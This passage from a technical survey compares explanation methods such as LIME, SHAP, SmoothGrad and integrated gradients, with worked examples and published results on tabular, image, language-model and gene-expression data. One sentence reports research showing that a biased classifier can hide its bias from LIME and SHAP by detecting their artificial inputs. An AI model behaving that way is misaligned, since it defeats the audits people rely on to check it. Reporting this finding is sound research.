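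LIME with equal weights gives the same scores here only because there are two features. Garreau and Mardaoui study a detector that returns 1 if every pixel in a given shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over p superpixels, LIME gives each one a score of about 1/2^(p−1). With four superpixels, the LIME scores are 1/8 each and add up to 1/2, while the Shapley values are 1/4 each and add up to 1.

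Shapley values also depend on how an absent feature is represented. Sarpong and Commey list three common choices: replacing it with a single baseline value, averaging over many reference values, or averaging over the inputs that share the values of the features still present. Suppose a model returns x1, and x2 always equals x1 in the data. If the input is (1, 1), both features average 0, and the baseline is that average, the first two choices give Shapley values of (1, 0). The third gives (0.5, 0.5), because knowing x2 reveals x1. The equal split may be reasonable in a study of the data, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses.

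### RISE

RISE (randomised input sampling for explanation), which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces superpixels with random masks. It draws a coarse grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image with a random shift, and multiplies the image by the result. After doing this thousands of times, it calculates the score of pixel i as

S(i) = [1 / (N · p)] · Σ over k of f(x · M_k) · M_k(i)

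where N is the number of masks, M_k is the k-th mask and p is the average mask value. For masks of only zeros and ones, this is the average output over the masks that kept the pixel.

In the running example with p = 0.5, RISE gives (1, 0.75). A feature the model ignored would get the overall average of 0.625, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The limit formula for LIME subtracts 0.625 from the same averages and doubles the result, so RISE and LIME with equal weights rank features identically if they use the same masks.

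### Access and cost

Akhtar (2023) notes in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* that query-based methods are the only option when a model's internals are unavailable. Because these methods have less information, they often rely on heuristics, and they still require a lot of computation.

The computation occlusion needs grows in proportion to the number of regions, because each query returns only one number and every region needs its own query. A single backward pass gives a derivative for every input feature.

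Even so, not every gradient method needs less computation in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, using sample sizes large enough that more samples would hardly change the explanations. The table gives the number of queries for LIME and KernelSHAP, and the number of forward and backward passes for the other two methods listed.

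| Method | Criminal records, 7 features | Loan applications, 20 features | News texts | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 100 |
| KernelSHAP | 128 | 3,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 400 |
| SmoothGrad | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 200 |

For photographs, the query-based methods needed the least computation because they scored only the regions outlined in the dataset. Scoring every pixel would have required far more queries.

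### Regions, randomness and unrealistic inputs

Query-based methods for images thus need a way to divide the image, and the division affects the scores. In the detector example, the total LIME assigns falls from 1 to 0.5 when the segmentation splits the shape into four parts instead of keeping it whole. Gradient methods need no regions, although users can sum the scores within regions afterwards.

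LIME's explanations can also change between runs. The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists three sources of uncertainty: the random sampling, the size of the neighbourhood, and differences in the model's behaviour from one data point to another. According to *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024), LIME sometimes finds no relevant region and gives every superpixel nearly the same small coefficient. One likely reason is that almost every copy hides about half the image, which may be too much for the classifier to recognise anything. Randomness does not distinguish methods that only query the model from gradient-based ones, because SmoothGrad is also random, and occlusion and exact Shapley values give the same result every time.

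A photograph with half its patches filled in looks like nothing in the training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it treats real photographs. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) instead fills the gaps with plausible content from a generative model. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a biased classifier can also hide its bias from LIME and SHAP by detecting the unrealistic copies these methods generate and responding to them as a harmless model would.

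Gradient methods only partly avoid this problem. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also run the model on unrealistic images. The plain gradient uses only the real photograph, but it measures the model's response to tiny changes, most of which would not produce a plausible photograph.

### The equivalence of C-LIME and SmoothGrad

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that one version of LIME computes the same quantity as SmoothGrad. This version, C-LIME, is for continuous features. It draws copies a from a normal distribution centred on the input x, queries the model and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares, without weights or a penalty. If both methods use the same noise, with covariance matrix Σ, then in expectation

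SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a))

If the noise is independent for each feature with variance σ², the score of feature i is the covariance between a_i and the output, divided by σ².

For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for the slopes of a regression. For SmoothGrad, the proof uses Stein's lemma, which states that cov(a, f(a)) = Σ · E[∇f(a)] for normally distributed a. With one feature, the lemma follows from the shape of the normal density p, whose derivative is p′(a) = −(a − x) · p(a) / σ². Therefore

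cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − x) · f(a) · p(a) da = −σ² ∫ f(a) · p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a) · p(a) da

The last step is integration by parts, and the boundary terms vanish because p falls to zero quickly. Dividing by σ² leaves the average derivative over the noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad.

In the running example at (2, 0.5) with σ = 1, SmoothGrad gave about (0.14, 0.14). C-LIME doesn't use gradients, but its best linear fit, 0.90 + 0.14·(a1 − 2) + 0.14·(a2 − 0.5), has the same two slopes.

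Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but the proof relies on integration by parts, which fails if the output jumps. Take a model that returns 1 for inputs above 0 and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so averaging gradients gives 0, but at x = 0 with σ = 1, C-LIME gives a slope of about 0.40. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary LIME, which switches features on and off. Galinkin therefore goes too far in concluding from the theorem that the distinction between perturbation and gradient methods is, on average, not meaningful.

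The two methods also need different numbers of samples. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME. In their experiments, the explanations were nearly identical after about 100 samples, but the datasets had at most 15 features. For a colour photograph with 150,528 input numbers, C-LIME would need at least 150,529 queries to determine its slopes and intercept.

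Because the formula contains only outputs, it can also estimate gradients from queries alone. With a small σ, the result approaches the plain gradient, but sampling error can then hide small differences in the output. Nudging each region of the image at each point on the path gives a similar estimate of integrated gradients. With 100 regions and 50 points, this takes 5,050 queries.

### Eight methods as linear approximations

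Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the connection to eight methods. They treat each method as finding the linear model closest to the original model over a neighbourhood of altered copies of the input, where closeness is measured by comparing either outputs or gradients. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the best match to a set of varying gradients is their average. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both use such an average.

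| Method | Altered copies | Quantity matched | Scores at (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients | (0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | Input plus normal noise | Gradients | (0.14, 0.14) |
| C-LIME, σ = 1 | Input plus normal noise | Outputs | (0.14, 0.14) |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | Input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients | (0.8, 0.2) |
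| LIME, equal weights | Random features set to zero | Outputs | (0.75, 0.25) |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero | Outputs | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Outputs | (0.5, 0) |

Han and colleagues compared seven of these methods, all except C-LIME, on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. The methods fell into two groups that gave similar explanations within each group. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad formed one, and gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion formed the other. The explanations from gradient times input and integrated gradients were therefore more like those from the query-based methods than those from the other two gradient methods.

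The earlier linear model of the flat's price shows why, because the first group returns the weights (3, 20) and the second returns the contributions (300, 40). Han and colleagues regard recovering the weights as a basic test of faithfulness, and for continuous data they recommend the first group or modified versions of the second group's gradient methods. This makes sense for measuring sensitivity, but (300, 40) is the right answer for measuring contribution.

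They also tested how well each method identifies unimportant features. The second group did best when they set the lowest-ranked features to zero, but the first group did best when they added noise to those features instead. A deletion test therefore favours methods that measure the effect of removal, so it is not a neutral test of faithfulness.

Their "no free lunch" theorem is that however accurate a linear explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as great as the largest error of the best linear model over all inputs. They construct that other neighbourhood around an input chosen to make the explanation fail, so the theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails anywhere a user would care about.

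### Versions of SHAP that use the model's internals

KernelSHAP only queries the model, but other versions of SHAP need access to its internals. Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's rules, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients as the expected gradients method does. Tree SHAP uses the branches of decision trees to compute SHAP values without trying every subset of features.

These versions do not all compute the same quantity. In the running example with the single baseline (0, 0), Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP reduce to DeepLIFT and integrated gradients respectively, and both give (0.8, 0.2), while the exact Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25). Knowing that a team "used SHAP" is therefore not enough to tell what access they had to the model or what they measured.

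### How often the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists about disagreement between explanations. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the scores themselves could not be compared across methods.

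The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the k highest-ranked features in two explanations. Suppose that for k = 3 one explanation ranks age (+), prior offences (+) and length of stay (−), and another ranks age (−), length of stay (−) and prior offences (+). The measures then give:

- Feature agreement, the share of features in both lists: 1.
- Rank agreement, which also requires the same position: 1/3.
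- Sign agreement, which requires the same sign but not the same position: 2/3.
- Signed rank agreement, which requires both: 0.

The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features in both explanations. One uses Spearman's rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs of features that appear in the same order in both.

They applied LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to models for the four kinds of data in the cost table. The criminal records came from COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. When the methods explained a neural network on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most other measures, but this means little at k = 5, because two random rankings of the seven features would share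 71% of their top five on average.

The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. These pairs fit the groups that Han and colleagues found. The same pattern appeared for logistic regression, which is almost as simple as a linear model, so model complexity cannot be the main cause of the disagreement.

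On news texts, the gradient methods instead agreed more with each other than with LIME and KernelSHAP. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning that fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same position in both explanations. LIME's rank correlation with other methods was 0.4–0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2–0.4.

On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. These figures are not comparable, because LIME and KernelSHAP ranked a photograph's outlined regions while the gradient methods ranked individual pixels. The study did not compare LIME or KernelSHAP with the gradient methods on photographs.

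Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. In 68% of responses, they judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in only 7%. Their reasons were mostly a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their intuition (32%), or the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data better (23%). None of these reasons is evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model, and choosing by intuition could hide the faults that an explanation is supposed to reveal.

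Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary heuristics or no solution, therefore represents 12 of the 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This could help users, but agreement is not evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can share the same fault. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that, for complex models, explanations of single predictions give no tangible information about the decision function unless the user knows that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. A user with query access can at least check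 stability by explaining several similar inputs.

### What queries can and cannot recover

Much of the disagreement concerns what each method computes. The plain gradient and integrated gradients both need access to the model's gradients, but the first measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution relative to a baseline. SmoothGrad also uses gradients, yet for any model without jumps it measures the same thing as C-LIME, which only queries the model. For such models, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all depend only on the function the model computes, so someone with enough queries could approximate any of them, and access to gradients mainly reduces the computation needed.

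Other methods produce scores that cannot be computed from queries alone. DeepLIFT gives different scores for networks A and B (from the section on relevance propagation), although both return the same output for every input. Queries cannot distinguish the two networks, so no query-based method can reproduce DeepLIFT's scores. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation also depend on how a network is built, not only on what it computes. Han and colleagues list all three among the methods that do not fit their framework.

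## Which models gradient methods can explain

Gradient methods can explain a model only if it has useful input gradients. This doesn't depend on how the model was trained, although a common rule of thumb is that gradient methods can explain any model trained by gradient descent. Some models trained in other ways have useful input gradients, while others have none even though gradients were central to their training.

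### Models trained without gradient descent

A saliency map depends on a model's weights, but not on how they were found. The running example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), was never trained, yet its gradient at (0.2, 0.3) is (1, 1). An evolutionary algorithm, which changes the weights at random and keeps the best-performing versions, also produces a network with ordinary input gradients.

Gradient methods can also explain models without layers of weights, such as the Gaussian process classifiers that Baehrens and colleagues studied. These classifiers compare a new input with the training examples, and their class probabilities usually vary smoothly with those similarities, so Baehrens and colleagues could differentiate the probabilities directly. Other classifiers, such as k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the closest training examples, return only a label. For these, they fitted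 a smooth probability estimate to the classifier's own predictions and differentiated that instead, so the accuracy of the estimate limits how faithful the resulting scores are to the classifier.

### Gradient-boosted trees

A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds 30,000, and returns a constant at the end of each branch. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees. At each step, it differentiates the loss with respect to the current prediction and fits the next tree to the negative of that derivative. For the squared error ½(y − F)², where y is the correct value and F is the current prediction, the negative derivative is y − F, so the next tree is fitted to the remaining error. This procedure does not make the output vary smoothly with the input.

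Suppose two trees with one question each add up to

g(x1, x2) = 0.5 · [x1 > 1] + 0.5 · [x2 > 0.3]

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 at (2, 0.5) and 0 at (0, 0), and occlusion gives each feature a score of 0.5. But the function is flat everywhere except at the thresholds, where it jumps and has no derivative, so the gradient is (0, 0) at almost every input.

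Averaging gradients along a path, as Sundararajan and colleagues do, doesn't help, because a tree has no slope anywhere. Both features get zero, although the scores should add up to 1. (Completeness fails because it requires a continuous output.)

One could replace each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, but the scores then depend on how gradual the curve is. With the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − t)/τ)) in place of each bracket, t is the threshold and a larger τ makes the curve more gradual. The gradient at (2, 0.5) is about (0.10, 0.24) for τ = 0.5 and about (0.0002, 0.52) for τ = 0.1. The score of x2 is thus about twice that of x1 for τ = 0.5 and more than 2,000 times as large for τ = 0.1. Tree SHAP uses the branches directly, so it doesn't require choosing τ.

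### What a model needs

A gradient method requires access to the model's weights and an output that is differentiable with respect to some continuous quantity. The derivative must also be informative.

Isolated corners, such as ReLU's, don't stop gradient methods from working, but every step between the output and the quantity of interest has to pass on a derivative. *scHFBiMamba* (2026) uses an encoder to compress the gene activity of single heart cells, then a classifier to predict disease. The paper notes that both parts must be differentiable to attribute the classifier's output to individual genes. If the classifier were a boosted tree, the derivatives would be zero before they reached the encoder.

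Gradient methods also cannot directly explain an output that changes only in jumps, because its derivative is zero between them. A class label, for example, is the position of the highest logit, so users differentiate the logit instead. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) studied a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from slight colour changes in a video of the face. The network returns a waveform, and a later step finds the frequency with the most power and converts it to beats per minute. With a fixed grid of frequencies, that step has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based explanation has to address the waveform rather than the heart rate.

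Even when a derivative exists, it can be a poor guide to how an input affects the output. If a table codes smoking as 0 or 1, the derivative at 0 measures the response to a very small increase in that value, but the model's training data may contain no values between 0 and 1. Comparing the outputs for 0 and 1 better shows how smoking status affects the prediction.

Whether a gradient method can be used depends on the user's access to the model as much as on the model itself. Huang and Chan (2026) acknowledge in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that their gradient method works only for language models with open weights. For other models, outside users have to use methods that only query the model.

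### The demands of each method

Most methods need something more than a derivative.

| Method | Additional demands |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None |
| Gradient times input | An input value of zero that means the feature is absent |
| SmoothGrad | Inputs that can take added noise, and a noise level |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline, and a continuous output along the path |
| DeconvNet and guided backpropagation | ReLU units (without them, both give the plain gradient) |
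| Relevance propagation | A rule for every type of layer |
| DeepLIFT | A baseline and a rule for every type of layer |
| CAM | Global average pooling followed by one linear layer |
| Grad-CAM and HiResCAM | An inner layer that preserves position, such as a convolutional feature map |

Needing a rule for every type of layer becomes a problem when a new architecture appears, as it did for relevance propagation with transformers. Chen and Nordling had a similar problem when they applied Beyond Intuition, a method that combines attention weights with integrated gradients, to a network called RhythmFormer. The method corrects each attention weight for how much the next matrix stretches or shrinks a token's vector. Each attention layer in RhythmFormer also has a parallel convolution, which the correction doesn't cover because a convolution isn't a matrix applied to one token at a time. So Chen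 and Nordling left the convolution out of the calculation, assuming that it affects all tokens about equally.

Chen and Nordling also had to reconsider the baseline, which is conventionally a black video. The software rescales each video so that zero is the clip's average colour. They kept this average as the baseline because a black video would be unlike anything in the training data.

Despite the missing branch, the method scored 0.92 on a faithfulness coefficient that runs from −1 to 1. The coefficient compares groups of pixels and rises when masking the higher-scored group changes the waveform more. The test may favour the method because it masks pixels with the same average colour that the method uses as its baseline.

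### Spiking and quantised networks

Some neural networks contain step functions, as decision trees do. In a spiking network, a unit fires when its total input crosses a threshold. A simplified unit returns 1 if x1 + x2 exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. At (0.8, 0.5), the total is 1.3 and the output is 1, but the derivative is zero. Gradient descent can't train such a unit with its true derivative, so in the backward pass researchers replace that derivative with a surrogate gradient, the slope of a smoother function.

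The same substitution can produce a saliency map. If z is the total input, one possible surrogate is the triangle max(0, 1 − |z − 1|), which is 0.7 at z = 1.3, so both inputs get a saliency of 0.7. A narrower triangle that reaches only 0.2 on either side of the threshold gives both inputs zero. The choice of surrogate changes the map without changing the trained network's predictions. Like guided backpropagation, this method modifies the backward pass, and its result isn't a derivative of the model.

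DeepLIFT is usually grouped with the gradient methods, but it can handle this unit, where the gradient itself fails, because it uses the average slope between two runs instead of a derivative. With a baseline of (0, 0), the unit's output rises by 1 while its total input rises by 1.3. DeepLIFT divides the rise in output in proportion to how much each input adds to that total, giving 0.62 to x1 and 0.38 to x2.

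Quantised networks store numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Rounding only the weights is harmless, because the weights are constants during explanation. Huang and Chan, for instance, tested a 4-bit version of a language model with 70 billion parameters. Rounding the activations causes a problem because nearby values, such as 2.30 and 2.31, both become 2, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero. The usual surrogate passes the signal back as if rounding had changed nothing. This is a reasonable approximation when the rounding steps are small compared with the changes that matter.

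### Word tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, but tokens 501 and 502 may have nothing in common, so a derivative with respect to the number would be meaningless. The model uses the number to look up an embedding, and every later step is differentiable.

Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, takes the derivatives at the embeddings and combines them across dimensions to get one score per token (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*).

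A token's gradient has one entry per embedding dimension, and as with the three colours of a pixel, the way these entries are combined can change the ranking. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and the gradients at two tokens are (3, −3) and (1, 1). Adding the entries gives 0 and 2, but taking the length of each gradient, the square root of the sum of squares, gives about 4.2 and 1.4, which reverses the ranking. The length measures how far a small shift of fixed size in the embedding could move the output, but it has no sign. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, adding the products across dimensions is the natural choice because it preserves their total.

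A token may also be too small a unit. Miglani and colleagues note that a tokenizer can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Users can add the signed scores of the two parts to get a score for the word. Adding lengths is harder to justify, because shifts in the two parts can reinforce or cancel each other.

The embeddings make the model differentiable, but most points between them don't correspond to any text. A small step along the gradient produces a vector that no text could produce, and the same is true of most points on the path from a zero embedding to a real one. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, mention Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren's earlier adaptation of integrated gradients to this discrete setting.

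### Text generated over many steps

A classifier returns one set of logits per input, but a language model returns one for every token it generates. Explaining a whole sentence therefore requires choosing what to differentiate. By default, Captum differentiates the log probability of a given sentence, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Since the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, an input token's score for the sentence is the sum of its scores for each token in the sentence.

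The total can hide effects that cancel out. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and measured how parts of the prompt affected the model's prediction that he likes golfing, hiking and cooking. They used sampled Shapley values, but these add up across output tokens in the same way. The city had a score of 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These sum to −0.07, so a single score for the three hobbies would suggest that the city hardly mattered. A grid with one row per input feature and one column per output token keeps the scores separate.

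Generation also includes a step that has no derivative, the choice of each token. The model's software adds the chosen token to the text, and later predictions depend on it. The gradient for the tenth generated token treats the previous nine as fixed inputs, so it doesn't include any effect that changing a word in the prompt would have had through those earlier tokens. Regenerating the text with an altered prompt does include that effect.

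### Tests on language models

Liu and colleagues developed three gradient methods that give each input token one score. Let y be the model's last hidden state, the vector from which it computes all its logits, and let x_t be the embedding of token t. The score is

influence of token t = ‖vᵀ · ∂y/∂x_t‖

where v is a direction that depends on the question, and the double bars stand for length. One backward pass gives the scores for all the tokens. In one example it took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 for the forward pass.

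In Semantic Scope, v is the vector that turns y into the logit of a chosen word, so the score is the length of that logit's plain input gradient. In Temperature Scope, v points in the direction of y. Making y longer multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so this version measures each token's effect on how concentrated the prediction is.

Fisher Scope measures the effect on the whole set of predicted probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. It therefore has a minimum at the original input, where its derivative is zero for every token, so the effect of a small change has to be measured by the curvature instead. For example, with a vocabulary of two words, shifting the difference between their logits by a small amount δ raises the divergence by about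 ½ · p(1 − p) · δ², where p is the probability of one of the words. Fisher Scope finds the direction in which a small shift of y changes the probabilities the most and uses it as v.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage from clues spread over many sentences. The other dataset contains German-to-English translations. For 1,000 passages from each, they set the embeddings of the highest-scored 5, 10 and 20% of tokens to zero and combined the resulting falls in the log probability of the correct token. The table gives results for four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset; larger falls are better.

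| Ranking | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.64 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.20 |

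Every gradient method beat the random ranking in all 12 combinations. For Semantic Scope, the fall was three to six times as large as with the random ranking, which is good evidence that plain gradients can find important tokens in these models. For each combination, Liu and colleagues compared the best of their three new methods with the best of the older ones. The new method was significantly better in ten combinations, but the gaps were often small.

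Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well without using the correct token, possibly because removing a token that affects every prediction also affects the correct one. The test therefore can't show whether a method isolates the evidence for one answer. In an example with a LLaMA model, Semantic Scope linked the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". Fisher Scope can't make that distinction because it gives one map for both predictions.

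Huang and Chan obtained less encouraging results with a different test. Their main comparison used Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three classification datasets and two that require longer answers. An existing test measures sufficiency by keeping each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and checking how close the model's prediction stays to the original. A companion test measures comprehensiveness by removing tokens with those probabilities and checking how much the prediction changes.

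These tests reward methods for having high scores on average. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens in expectation, while the plain gradient kept 21. Random scores contain no information about the model, yet their sufficiency result was 0.132, compared with 0.087 for the plain gradient.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power. They choose the power for each method so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, a power of 0.5 turns scores of 0.25 and 0.64 into 0.5 and 0.8, which preserves their order but raises their average from about 0.45 to 0.65. They repeated the tests for shares from 5% to 95% and calculated the area under the curve.

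After the correction, the plain gradient beat random scores on average sufficiency for both models (0.50 against 0.43 and 0.47 against 0.37). On comprehensiveness, it clearly beat them for one model (0.88 against 0.78) but not for the other (0.49 against 0.50). On SST2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, random scores beat the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on comprehensiveness for both models. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random scores only when the target share was above about half. They couldn't tell whether this was because the models need context or because the methods rank tokens badly.

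They also proposed Grad-ELLM, which resembles Grad-CAM but uses the attention layers instead of a convolutional feature map. It computes a map for each generated token and had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models. For one model, its lead over DeepLIFT (0.92 to 0.89) depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, whose values are several times larger than those of the other datasets. Without that dataset, both methods average 0.55.

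The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues removed at most the highest-scored fifth of the tokens, and many of their passages depend on specific clues. Huang and Chan tested the whole distribution of scores, mostly on different kinds of task. Gradients may be good at finding a few decisive tokens but poor at ranking the rest. Both tests also set embeddings to zero, which doesn't correspond to any real text.

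Smaller comparisons often rely on whether the maps look sensible. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, favoured integrated gradients over KernelSHAP and attention weights for a small sentiment classifier, partly because integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful". This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the model used those words.

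### Tests on gene expression

Gene-expression data seem ideal for gradient methods because each input is a continuous measurement of a gene's activity. *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, 2026) explained a network that identifies 33 types of tumour from the activity of 60,660 genes with 93.1% accuracy. Gradient times input ranked well-known tissue markers highly, including the genes for albumin (made by the liver) and thyroglobulin (made by the thyroid). Its gene lists had 54 statistically significant associations with known gene signatures, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes with similar activity and none for the plain gradient.

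Gene lists made without a trained network also produced significant associations that matched the tissue. One ranked genes by their average activity, and another used the attributions of an untrained network. This result therefore isn't strong support for gradient times input, since an explanation can be biologically plausible without describing the classifier.

Grundy then replaced the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how far the classification margin fell. (The margin is usually the lead of the correct class's logit over its closest rival.)

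| Ranking | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
| Attributions of an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | Less than 1 |
| Random genes with similar activity | Less than 1 |

The untrained network serves the same purpose as in the randomisation tests, since its attributions can't reflect anything learned from the data. Grundy presumably used it only to choose the genes, then replaced them in the trained classifier's input, because an untrained classifier would have little margin to lose. The untrained ranking produced a fall of 19.9, about 70% of the 28.6 for gradient times input on the trained network. A likely reason is that multiplying by the input ranks very active genes highly even when the gradients are random. In a liver tumour, these would include albumin, which does help to identify the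 tissue. The difference of 8.7 between the two rankings is therefore better evidence of what training added than the 28.6.

The plain gradient was as easy to compute as gradient times input, but it was uninformative in this test, probably because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. A nearly inactive gene can have a large derivative even though replacing its value hardly changes the output. On language models, the plain gradient did about as well as gradient times input, perhaps because embeddings vary much less in size across tokens than activity varies across genes.

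Tests that replace genes also favour some methods over others. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) makes this point about genetic variants and reports two tests. The first sets the top variants to a reference value one by one, which treats them as independent, as integrated gradients does along a straight line. The second moves the altered profile to the nearest one that occurs in real people, which favours the paper's own method. The paper gives more weight to the first, which is biased against its method.

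Other biological studies apply gradient methods to different kinds of input and output. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) used gradient times input to score features in metabolic networks, where one reaction can connect many molecules. This method did substantially better than random scores on all four networks and beat a model designed to be interpretable on two of them. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) used relevance propagation to explain a model's prediction of one gene's activity from the activity of others. It compared the scores with a known network of gene regulation in a controlled setting, which is a stricter check than looking for familiar markers.

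Even a faithful explanation of Grundy's classifier may reveal little about cancer, because the signatures mostly reflected the tissue a tumour came from, not processes specific to malignancy. The marker lists also changed when the same kind of network started training from different random weights. Their average overlap, the number of shared genes divided by the number of distinct genes across both lists, was 0.23. Two lists of ten genes with that overlap would share fewer than four.

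## How well the classification schemes hold up

Surveys often put the same explanation method in different classes, mostly because they sort by different properties. Some sort methods by how they compute their scores, and others by what the scores mean or what the user receives.

### The main schemes

Wang and colleagues divide gradient-based methods into four classes. The plain gradients class covers methods that use a single backward pass, including gradient times input, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. The integrated gradients class covers methods that collect gradients along a path. The bias gradients class covers methods that also attribute part of the output to the network's biases, and the denoising class covers SmoothGrad and VarGrad. The scheme excludes perturbation methods, surrogate methods such as LIME, and decomposition methods such as relevance propagation.

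Some of the boundaries in this scheme are weak. Denoising overlaps with the other classes because users can add it to almost any gradient method. For example, VarGrad applied to integrated gradients belongs to two classes. The scheme also includes gradient times input but excludes relevance propagation, even though the two give the same scores in ReLU networks when relevance propagation uses the epsilon rule.

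The plain class mixes true derivatives with modified ones. One of its members, RectGrad, passes the signal back through a ReLU unit only if the unit's activation times the signal exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0, this is the guided backpropagation rule. With a threshold of 1, RectGrad blocks a signal of 1.5 at a unit with an activation of 0.5, because their product is 0.75. Guided backpropagation passes the same signal.

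Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues took a narrower subject in *There and Back Again* (2020), which puts several backpropagation methods into one framework.

*Saliency Maps* classifies pixel attribution methods in two ways. The first separates perturbation-based from gradient-based methods. The second separates gradient-only methods, which show whether changing a pixel would change the prediction, from path-attribution methods, which divide the difference between the predictions for the image and a reference image among the pixels. LIME and SHAP count as path-attribution methods. The name is misleading because neither integrates along a path, but the grouping has some support. Han and colleagues found that integrated gradients gave explanations more like those of LIME and KernelSHAP than those of the plain gradient.

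The chapter is less convincing when it places Grad-CAM among the gradient-only methods. According to the chapter, a positive score from these methods means that higher colour values would raise the class probability. This is not true of Grad-CAM, which multiplies averaged gradients by the activations of an inner layer.

Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) sort by five mathematical choices:

- The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent.
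- The reference is what the input is compared with.
- The path leads from the reference to the input.
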